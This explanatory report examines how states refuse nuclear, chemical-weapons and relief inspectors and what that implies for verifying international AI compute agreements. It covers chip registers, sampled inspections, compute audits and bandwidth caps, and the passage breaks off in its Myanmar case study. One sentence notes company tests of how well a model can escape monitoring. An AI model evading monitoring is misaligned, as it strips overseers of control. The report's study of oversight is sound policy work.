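# State refusal of inspectors and what it means for verifying international AI agreements

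## Consent, inspection and the ways a state can refuse

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let international inspectors into those sites since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In the quarter before that report, the inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr in Iran.

Inspectors, like foreign relief workers after a cyclone, can enter a country only if its government agrees, which is why Iran can keep them out. Lawyers call this agreement consent. A state can give it once, by joining a treaty, or separately for each visit, and it can take it back. Refusal here means any act that denies inspectors or relief workers the access they ask for, from openly saying no to never issuing a visa.

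Inspectors mostly check declarations. A declaration is a state's own list of the sites, materials or equipment that a treaty covers, and inspectors compare it with what they find in the buildings. If the state keeps them out, the list may still be true, but nobody outside can tell, and other governments have to decide how to respond to a country they can no longer check.

### Why entry needs consent

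A state's legal ground for refusing inspectors is sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on this principle. Article 2 treats members as equal sovereigns, bars them from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence, and gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". An inspector who entered a laboratory without the state's consent would be exercising foreign authority on its territory, however good the cause.

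Disaster relief follows the same principle. The UN General Assembly's 1991 guidelines for emergency aid, in resolution 46/182, made help depend on the consent of the affected country. Many lawyers accept that, under the law of war, a government may not arbitrarily withhold consent to relief for civilians. But no court is in place to decide whether a refusal is arbitrary while the aid is held at the border.

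The one general exception is enforcement by the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which the Charter's rule on domestic jurisdiction does not limit. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations, and turn to armed force if those fall short. Under Article 25, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can order a state to admit inspectors even if the state objects, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

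Such an order needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council merely recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but the Charter contains no such duty for Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a binding order against itself or a friendly state. In November 2017, for example, Russia vetoed even a one-month extension of the body that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria (Trapp and Tang, 2021, *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*).

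A binding order obliges the state to admit inspectors, but the state still commands the guards at the site, so it can keep them out in practice.

### Joining, admitting and staying

A state consents when it joins a treaty, again when it admits a particular team of inspectors, and, less visibly, for as long as it stays in the treaty.

States are free to choose whether to join a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, cannot impose its checks on them. Its founding Statute lets it apply these checks, known as safeguards, to a state's own nuclear activities "at the request of a State" and requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States". The duty to accept safeguards comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires every party without nuclear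 weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. A state that has not joined a treaty has no duty under it to admit inspectors. Syria, for example, did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until 2013, during a war in which they had already been used.

Admitting a team is more complicated than it sounds. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, and it gives the agency a plain "right to make inspections". That right then passes through a string of small permissions:

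- The agency's Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state has 30 days to answer. If it objects, then or at any later time, the agency must propose someone else.
- The inspector may need a visa, which the state must grant "as quickly as possible". The text sets no number of days.
- For most visits the agency gives notice, naming the inspectors and the places they will go. The minimum for a routine visit is 24 hours at the more sensitive plants and a week elsewhere. The agency may make some routine visits unannounced.
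- State officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not delay them. On a routine visit the inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the two sides have agreed beforehand, and to the records.

The Statute provides for broader access, "at all times to all places and data", but the negotiated agreement sets the terms that apply in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar step at the start. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each state answers in writing, within 30 days, whether it accepts each inspector on the list.

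Each of these permissions is reasonable on its own. A government has good reason to care who enters its enrichment plant, and the agency's model text requires inspectors to protect industrial secrets. But an official can also stop a visit by withholding any one of these permissions, without the state having to repudiate a treaty.

A state can also refuse inspectors by withdrawing from the treaty. A safeguards agreement on the IAEA's model lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT, so leaving the treaty ends the inspectors' right of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty". A state must give 90 days' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state itself decides whether the events are serious enough. The NPT has nearly the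 same clause, with three months' notice. The waiting period gives other governments time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for the end of inspections. It also gives the state bargaining power, because pressing too hard for access to a single building risks driving it out of the treaty.

### Seven forms of refusal

Governments have kept outsiders away in at least seven ways.

- Open refusal is a plain no. In June 2026 Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let the IAEA inspect the damaged sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026).
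- Delay means that the answer does not come. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008 Myanmar's military government left foreign relief workers waiting weeks for visas.
- Conditions are demands that outsiders must meet first. Iran's atomic chief wanted an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), a report from the Iranian state broadcaster.
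- Denied visas or rejected inspectors keep out particular people. In 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of the UN inspection teams.
- Removed equipment blinds the inspectors between visits. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex.
- Suspension stops a state's cooperation while it remains a party. Russia did this in February 2023 with New START, its treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons.
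- Withdrawal ends the state's membership of the treaty. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and the Security Council called on it to reconsider.

A state can switch from one form of refusal to another without ever admitting inspectors. Three months after the demand for a protocol, Iran's nuclear chief wanted the IAEA to condemn the American and Israeli strikes before it asked for access (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*).

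Delay and conditions are probably the hardest forms of refusal to answer, because a state may have honest reasons for them. A bombed building, for example, may really be dangerous to enter. Under the IAEA's model agreement, if a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" call for tighter limits on access, it and the agency must promptly work out arrangements that still let the agency do its job. A state that asks for special rules is therefore not yet in breach. Continued requests eventually amount to refusal, but the model text does not set a number of days after which they do.

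### What the IAEA and the OPCW can do after a refusal

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, makes the agency's decisions. Each member has one vote, a simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and no member has a veto. The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, runs the staff, including the inspectors, under the Board's authority.

The Board has two ways to act on a refusal. If it decides that some step by the state is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take that step without delay, even while the two sides are still disputing what the agreement means. It can also find that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. Unusually, this finding requires only that the agency cannot tell whether the state moved material towards a bomb, not proof that it did. A state that shuts out inspectors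 helps create that uncertainty. Most disputes under the model agreement can go to a panel of three arbitrators, but a finding of this kind cannot, so the state cannot delay it through arbitration.

The consequences are milder. The Board can report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of equipment and material. If a state persistently violates its obligations, the agency's General Conference, made up of all members, can suspend its rights of membership by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. A government that needs little help from the agency can withstand these measures for a long time.

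The IAEA can also seek a special inspection, a visit outside the routine, when it judges that the information it has from a state is inadequate. But the model agreement still provides for access "in agreement with the State", and a disagreement goes back to the Board or to arbitration. Heinonen (2010) wrote in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the agency was reluctant to use this power and that its reluctance called its authority into question. His criticism carries some weight because he had run the agency's safeguards department until that year.

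The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under *Article VIII* of the Convention, it has a Conference of all the member states, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors. The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide matters of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. When the Council doubts a state's compliance, it consults that state and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date. After that, it can inform the other parties, take the matter to the Conference and recommend measures. It must take grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

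The Conference can suspend a state's rights but cannot expel it. It first used that power in April 2021, when it took away Syria's vote and its right to stand for the Council. Trapp and Tang, who both worked for the OPCW, call the organisation's sanctions "limited in scope and impact", and it is hard to disagree, because a state that has decided to hide chemical weapons will not give them up to regain a vote.

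The IAEA's own staff can seek an unusual inspection. FDD (2021), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, points out, however, that the OPCW's staff cannot ask for access to a suspect site that a state has not declared. Another member state has to request what the convention calls a challenge inspection. Stopping one takes three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 votes, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, so a state with only a few allies there cannot block it. The state can still refuse to let the inspectors in, and FDD notes that it "can simply ignore" its legal obligations.

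Both organisations, when their own measures run out, hand the problem to the Security Council, and there the veto comes back in.

### How relief differs from inspection

A nervous government sees aid workers and weapons inspectors in much the same way, as foreigners with radios and vehicles who travel to places where it doesn't want them.

The fear of spying has some basis. While looking for Osama bin Laden, the CIA ran a sham vaccination campaign in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, and Pakistan later ordered the foreign staff of the charity Save the Children to leave. American intelligence also exploited the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. Governments also fear for their own survival, since relief workers can show a population that its rulers have failed it. Admitting inspectors doesn't guarantee safety either. Iraq let them back in November 2002, and a US-led coalition invaded less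 than four months later.

If food relief goes well, people eat and the host government can claim some of the credit. An inspection at best gives the host a clean report, and at worst gives its enemies proof of a violation. A government with something to hide therefore has a reason to refuse inspectors that it does not have for refusing food aid.

Refusing inspectors also harms different people than refusing relief does. A government that turns away relief hurts its own citizens, often within days, whereas turning away inspectors leaves other states without knowledge of what it is doing, and they lose more as the record from cameras, seals and visits goes out of date. A refused inspection is also some evidence against the state, since others will ask what it is hiding, while refusing an aid convoy may show little more than suspicion or pride.

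Inspection is also harder to salvage than aid when a state refuses to admit foreigners. The government can still accept foreign supplies and let local people distribute them. Some of the aid may go missing, but some still arrives. Inspection cannot be delegated to the host in the same way, because its purpose is to check the host's own account. Satellites can partly replace inspectors at a missile silo, but they reveal much less about activity inside a building.

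AI systems are trained in data centres. If governments agreed to limit that training and check the limits on site, their inspectors would need each state's consent to enter and to keep returning. Those states would include the United States and China, which both hold a veto in the UN Security Council. What could the parties write into the agreement beforehand so that it still works if one of them refuses inspectors?

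## Proposals to inspect data centres and audit AI computing

Inspectors can check a rule only if it refers to something they can see or count. Proposals for AI agreements therefore mostly concern compute, the computing work behind an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers create a model in a training run, using thousands of specialised chips to process text and other data for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes the same kind of chips. Training and inference mostly happen in data centres, large buildings full of chips with heavy power and cooling equipment.

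### What an agreement could limit

Researchers most often discuss a ceiling on the size of training runs. Lawmakers have already set thresholds for training compute, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two. The EU's AI Act puts requirements on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules, set its threshold at 10^26. A treaty could ban training runs above a similar threshold.

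Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days, or 10,000 of them more than nine months.

Governments could instead limit the number of chips, their location, or what their owners do with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives the example of compulsory tests. Before releasing a powerful model widely, a developer would have to show how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a blunter rule that companies would have to use all their compute for inference during a temporary pause.

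Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons even after those five years, because the devices move around and armies guard them closely. They considered a joint project to which several states contribute chips and money easy to verify, since the partners see what happens to their contributions.

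### Why the proposals start with chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a drive without an outsider noticing, but compute requires physical chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. The best AI chips far outperform ordinary processors, so a developer cannot easily do without them. However, Harack and colleagues note that the strongest graphics cards for home computers are nearly as capable as these chips, so an agreement would have to cover them or accept that it leaves them out.

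*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so a violator would not need one large data centre. Small sites are hard to find, but the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. A ban would give developers more reason to spread out, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

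A verifier has to establish that the declared computing is what the host claims and that the host has declared everything. Baker and colleagues split each task in two. For declared computing, the verifier checks that the models and their outputs came from the stated process, and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared computing, it checks that known data centres have no unexplained working hours and that nobody has a hidden one. Most of the methods below are much better at testing a declaration than at finding a hidden site.

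### What outsiders can learn without entering

A chip register would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. The verifier would first locate each chip, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then track it. If a chip was on the manufacturer's list but not in any data centre, someone would have to explain where it went. Manufacturers already keep sales records, but no international body collects them.

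A country that buys its chips abroad cannot stop the sellers from sharing their records, so a chip register would partly work without its consent. This works less well when a country makes its own chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip while it tried to build its own supply, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, complete records of the chips it makes will exist only in China.

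A state can observe another state's data centres by satellite without permission. Arms-control treaties call a state's own satellites and sensors its national technical means. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling plant and power lines, and heat images might give a rough idea of how heavily it is being used. They cannot show which model the chips are training. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Harack and colleagues likewise think that methods a state can use alone reveal the broad outline of another state's computing but little detail, although they also make it riskier to leave a site off the declaration. Spies and hackers can find out more, but a state would need extraordinary luck to keep reliable access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

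Public information is the cheapest source of evidence. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) proposes an AI version of a database used by IAEA nuclear inspectors. The database collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries by hand. An AI version could add patent filings and shipping data for chips. Independent researchers could build it without asking any government, but Krawec concedes that its coverage would have gaps, and a state that wants to hide a data centre will not announce it publicly.

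### Cameras, seals and counting chips

Once inside, inspectors can start with simple tasks such as counting the chips, comparing their types and numbers with the declaration, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. Seals on doors and server racks show whether anyone has opened them between visits. These measures are meant to maintain what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the monitored items are. If the host switches off the cameras for a month, the inspectors have to locate every chip again.

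MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says governments could send inspectors to data centres almost immediately, using existing technology. The inspections would need detailed terms of access, including rules for protecting secrets during a visit, which chemical weapons inspectors call managed access.

Inspectors do not have to open every server. Suppose a declared site contains 100,000 chips and somebody has tampered with 1,000 of them, or 1%. Each chip that the inspectors pick at random then has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that 300 picks all land on sound chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore find at least one bad chip with a probability of

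1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share that are bad, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1% are bad, checking about 300 would be enough even at a site of a million chips. Inspectors would need to check almost 3,000 to find a bad chip if there were only 100 among 100,000.

One per cent is a sensible share to look for because, at the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 chips running for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

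The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips themselves and that their examination always detects tampering. If it detected only half the cases, they would need to pick about 600 chips. The calculation no longer holds if the host can steer them towards certain racks. The inspectors also draw their sample from the host's own declaration, so even a perfect result provides no information about a building that the host never declared. Sampling reduces the work of inspection, but it does little for inspectors who are still waiting for visas.

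### Checking what the chips computed

A correct chip count leaves open what the chips did. The main proposal for finding out is compute accounting, which works much like a financial audit:

1. The operator of the data centre logs every workload, with the chips it used, how long it took, and the code and data that went into it.
2. For each record the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data. The string does not reveal the data, but the operator can no longer alter the record without the string ceasing to match.
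3. The verifier picks some of the logged workloads at random and re-runs parts of them on other chips, to see whether the results agree.
4. The verifier adds up the chip-hours behind the confirmed workloads and compares them with what the whole site could have delivered, which power meters help to estimate. The site passes if too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for every day, so small percentage errors matter. On the same assumptions as before, 6% of such a site's work over a year comes to about 7.6 × 10^25 operations. A 6% error might be acceptable in financial accounting, but here it is more than seven times a treaty ceiling of 10^25 operations.

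Re-running the samples is the hard part. The verifier needs the real code and data, which the owner may regard as its most valuable secrets. The verifier therefore also needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". AI chips also do not always produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so an honest operator can fail a check that requires exact matches. An operator could also prepare misleading records, and Baker and colleagues list developing tests to expose them as an unsolved research problem.

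The Oxford study proposes to solve the secrecy problem with a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The state under examination would bring in its data in encrypted form, and the commitments would prove that its own chips had used the same data. The other side would bring in tests, some of them secret. The neutral data centre would run the tests and release only the results, so neither side would see the other's material. Harack and colleagues think the scheme could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

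The proposal includes two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The other uses special network equipment that records a commitment to all the traffic between chips. The network technology is mature, but nobody yet knows how much it would cost or how long it would take to install on a large scale. In either case, the parties would also have to inspect the hardware in every data centre the agreement covers and monitor it afterwards, so states would still have to admit foreign inspectors to their own buildings even with a neutral site.

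Devices could do part of this work between visits. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared workload. Power meters and similar sensors would show whether a site is doing more computing than its operator declared. Chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. However, each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and current chips do not protect the key well enough against a determined state.

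A cap on bandwidth is cruder and, perhaps for that reason, more promising. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chip answering users sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to inspect the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to read the owner's code.

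*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a compute audit for a single company. The company logs its workloads and sorts them into work that makes its AI more capable and work that does not, such as serving customers. It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category, and an outside auditor checks them. In the paper's example, a company under no limits uses 66% of its compute to make its AI more capable, and one that has slowed down uses 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. They also admit that the boundary between the two categories is hard to define, and an auditor would presumably spend much of the time arguing about it.

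### Asking the people who work there

A large training run needs many staff, any of whom might report a violation. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden site or a false log, which cameras in a declared building would not show. Inspectors can also interview engineers separately and compare their accounts. Both methods have long been used in other fields and need no new technology.

How well staff interviews and whistleblowing work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the government. A government running a secret project can choose staff for their loyalty and threaten their families. It can also refuse interviews or insist that an official sits in. Whistleblowers don't need the state's permission, but they need a safe way to reach the verifier and protection afterwards.

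The table sets out what each method would still offer if the host withheld its consent.

| Method | What it can detect | Does it exist in 2026? | Does it work without the host's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Chips missing between factory and data centre | Partly; sellers keep records, but there is no international register | Partly; foreign suppliers can share records, domestic ones may not |
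| Satellite images and outside power data | Large buildings, cooling plant, power lines | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations | Yes, with uncertain results | Yes |
| Cameras and seals | Chips removed, racks opened between visits | Yes, from nuclear inspection | No |
| On-site inspection | Wrong counts or types of chip, tampering | Yes, but no AI agreement provides for it | No |
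| Workload records with re-run samples | False or missing entries at a known site | No; needs a computer that both sides trust | No |
| Network taps, bandwidth caps, power sensors | Work that differs from the declaration, links for large training runs | Mostly designs; bandwidth caps need only small changes to existing technology | No |
| Functions built into chips | A chip's location, the code it runs | Partly; protection against tampering is too weak | Partly; a maker can build them in before sale, but the host can disconnect the chip |
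| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Yes | Yes, at a risk to the person |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Yes | Rarely; the host controls access to the staff |

Methods that work without the host's consent mostly show that a building or shipment exists. To learn what the chips compute, a verifier nearly always needs the host's cooperation or an insider willing to risk sharing the information.

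### Where the designs disagree

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and found a plausible workaround for every practical problem they identified. However, they expect that states could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, which leaves the three layers that rely on people.

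Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. This is true of the technology, since a flaw in a chip does not break a power meter, but most of the layers depend on the same government's consent. A government that shuts out inspectors can disconnect the network taps and sensors on the same day, stop the interviews and take its chips off any network that reports their location. That would leave only whistleblowers and foreign spies, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear. The six layers therefore protect well against a state that cheats while staying in the agreement, but only about two remain if a state openly refuses inspection.

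Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblowers are reliable enough to verify an agreement on their own, and would use them alongside the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblowers to be effective. They disagree about how well a state can keep its own staff quiet, which engineers cannot settle and which presumably differs between countries.

Researchers also disagree about hardware. Baker and colleagues think that functions built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The Oxford group is wary of adding new functions to chips, because a leading AI chip is so intricate that outsiders cannot confirm its whole structure without destroying it. A government would have to trust that its rival, or its rival's supplier, had hidden nothing inside. Replacing the world's chips would also take years. The Oxford group therefore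 prefers separate devices, simple enough for both sides to examine, and suggests that engineers might build and install them after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow almost two years to design and test one such device, a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip and monitors it. Baker and colleagues give no date but list several unsolved problems with network taps. Their caution seems the safer guide so far, since engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices.

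Scher and Thiergart instead propose making up for immature technology with more access. If chips cannot yet report their own location, governments can send people to count them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. I find no technical fault in this, since counting objects in a building doesn't require new research.

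The drawback is political, because inspections depend on consent more than any other approach does. A government might tolerate a sealed device on a network cable, but inspections require it to admit foreigners repeatedly, and it can refuse each visit.

Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI equivalent of each, asking how complex it would be, whether it needed several countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail, and rates them lower the more they depend on consent. The public database described above rates high. Voluntary reporting, in which developers publish more than the rules require, rates medium because companies have to agree to it. She gives the lowest rating to an inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states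 send to the IAEA. Such a list is technically easy to write, but no international body has the authority to demand it.

These studies are not fully independent. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND paper and the Oxford study, and Scher also contributed to the Oxford study, though not all of its authors endorse every claim in it. Their shared optimism is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same view from three unconnected teams would be.

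### Cheaper training and the trouble with compute thresholds

Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty that banned training runs above that size would have allowed all of them. The training figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

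*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warned that better algorithms would keep reducing the amount a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more of the systems it was meant to cover.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, drew a bleak conclusion: if strong models need so little compute, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it only postpones the difficulty if algorithms go on improving.

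Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would take 10,000 chips 29 days, rather than 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have many more sites to visit. They would also have more models to deal with. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The Oxford group's design covers small data centres too, because the group assumed from the start that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers would learn to train across scattered sites.

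Another option is to measure the model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan values the measure but objects to relying on it alone, because it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Limits on loss could also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

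Anthropic would rather combine independent evaluators inside the company with tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new AI it performs itself. These tests probably track danger better than a count of operations, but they require far more access. An inspector can count chips without seeing a model, while someone testing its abilities needs the model itself, or at least a trusted computer that runs it. As compute becomes a poorer guide to danger, verification requires states to consent to more access.

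The figures are most a problem for rules that set a fixed compute ceiling on a single training run. They are less of a problem for chip registers and compute audits, because a developer still needs chips for experiments and for serving users as well as for the final training run, and an audit like Dean and Larsen's measures all of that work together.

### Agreements and audits in December 2026

No treaty in force provides for international inspections of data centres or audits of AI compute. Krawec notes that there is also no international regulatory body for AI, so a state would have nowhere to send a declaration.

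In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House statement uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to AI. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

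Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The announced terms contain no inspections, and it is hard to imagine how inspectors would check a commitment about what happens inside a military command. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

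Audits of companies are closer to happening. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* contains figures on how the company divides its compute and a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems.

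In all these audits, consent comes from the companies rather than the American government. If a company shut its auditors out, Congress could pass a law requiring it to let them in. The Accord gives neither China nor the United States the right to inspect data centres in the other country.

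## Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis, 2008

Cyclone Nargis reached the Ayeyarwady Delta, the low-lying rice country of southern Myanmar, on the night of 2 May 2008. Winds of up to 200 kilometres an hour drove a storm surge three to four metres high over the villages. About 140,000 people died or went missing, and the storm severely affected 2.4 million. It wrecked three quarters of the delta's hospitals and clinics, so relief agencies feared a second wave of deaths from hunger and disease.

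Myanmar's military government said within three days of the cyclone that it would accept foreign help, but for another eighteen days it kept out most of the foreign staff who knew how to run a relief operation of this size, mainly by not giving them visas.

### From landfall to the promise of access

Julie Belanger and Richard Horsey, who worked for the UN in Yangon and Bangkok, reconstructed the standoff in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Negotiating humanitarian access to cyclone-affected areas of Myanmar*. Before the storm, the UN's acting coordinator in Myanmar had offered help and warned that relief teams would need immediate access to the affected areas. Officials indicated informally on 4 May that they were open to assistance, and told diplomats so formally on 5 May. They meant government-to-government aid in support of their own effort. They did nothing to speed up visas or relax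 the permit rules for foreigners travelling outside Yangon.

Agencies already working in Myanmar sent their local staff into the delta, some within a day. But nobody in the country had handled a disaster on this scale, so the agencies were slow to find out who needed what and to organise transport for large quantities of supplies. Local employees, many with damaged homes, worked for long stretches with nobody to replace them. The political scientist Julian Junk (2015) reports in *Testing Boundaries* that the government also seized two air deliveries from the UN's World Food Programme and deported a Qatari search-and-rescue team.

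On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for a UN resolution that would authorise aid deliveries and impose them on the government. American, French and British naval vessels loaded with supplies took up positions at the edge of Myanmar's waters. The US Navy called its ships a Marine Expeditionary Strike Group, a name unlikely to reassure anyone ashore. On 12 May an American military plane brought relief goods to Yangon, along with Admiral Timothy Keating, the head of US forces in the Pacific. The authorities learned he was on board only shortly before it landed. On 17 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, told the BBC that he would not rule out dropping aid without permission.

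Myanmar was meanwhile letting its neighbours in. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a group of ten states that Myanmar had joined in 1997, sent an assessment team about a week after the cyclone. On 19 May its foreign ministers met in Singapore and proposed that ASEAN coordinate the international aid. Four days later the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, met Myanmar's ruler, Senior General Than Shwe, who promised to let international relief staff into the affected areas.

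Officials did not issue all the visas immediately. They had a large backlog of requests and, according to Belanger and Horsey, did not fully understand what the promise required.

### Why the government kept relief workers out

Only the generals know why they hesitated, and they did not explain. Belanger and Horsey think four factors probably mattered:

- Self-reliance. Since the 1960s Myanmar's governments had taught that the country must look after itself, even at the price of hardship. They held this view partly out of national pride and partly out of fear for the state's survival.
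- Inexperience. Officials had little idea what an international relief operation involved. They had seen aid organisations pour into the Indonesian province of Aceh after the 2004 tsunami and worried about controlling such an influx. Some also worried, apparently sincerely, about where the relief workers would sleep.
- Politics at home. The country was due to vote on a new constitution a week after the storm, and economic grievances had set off large demonstrations only eight months earlier.
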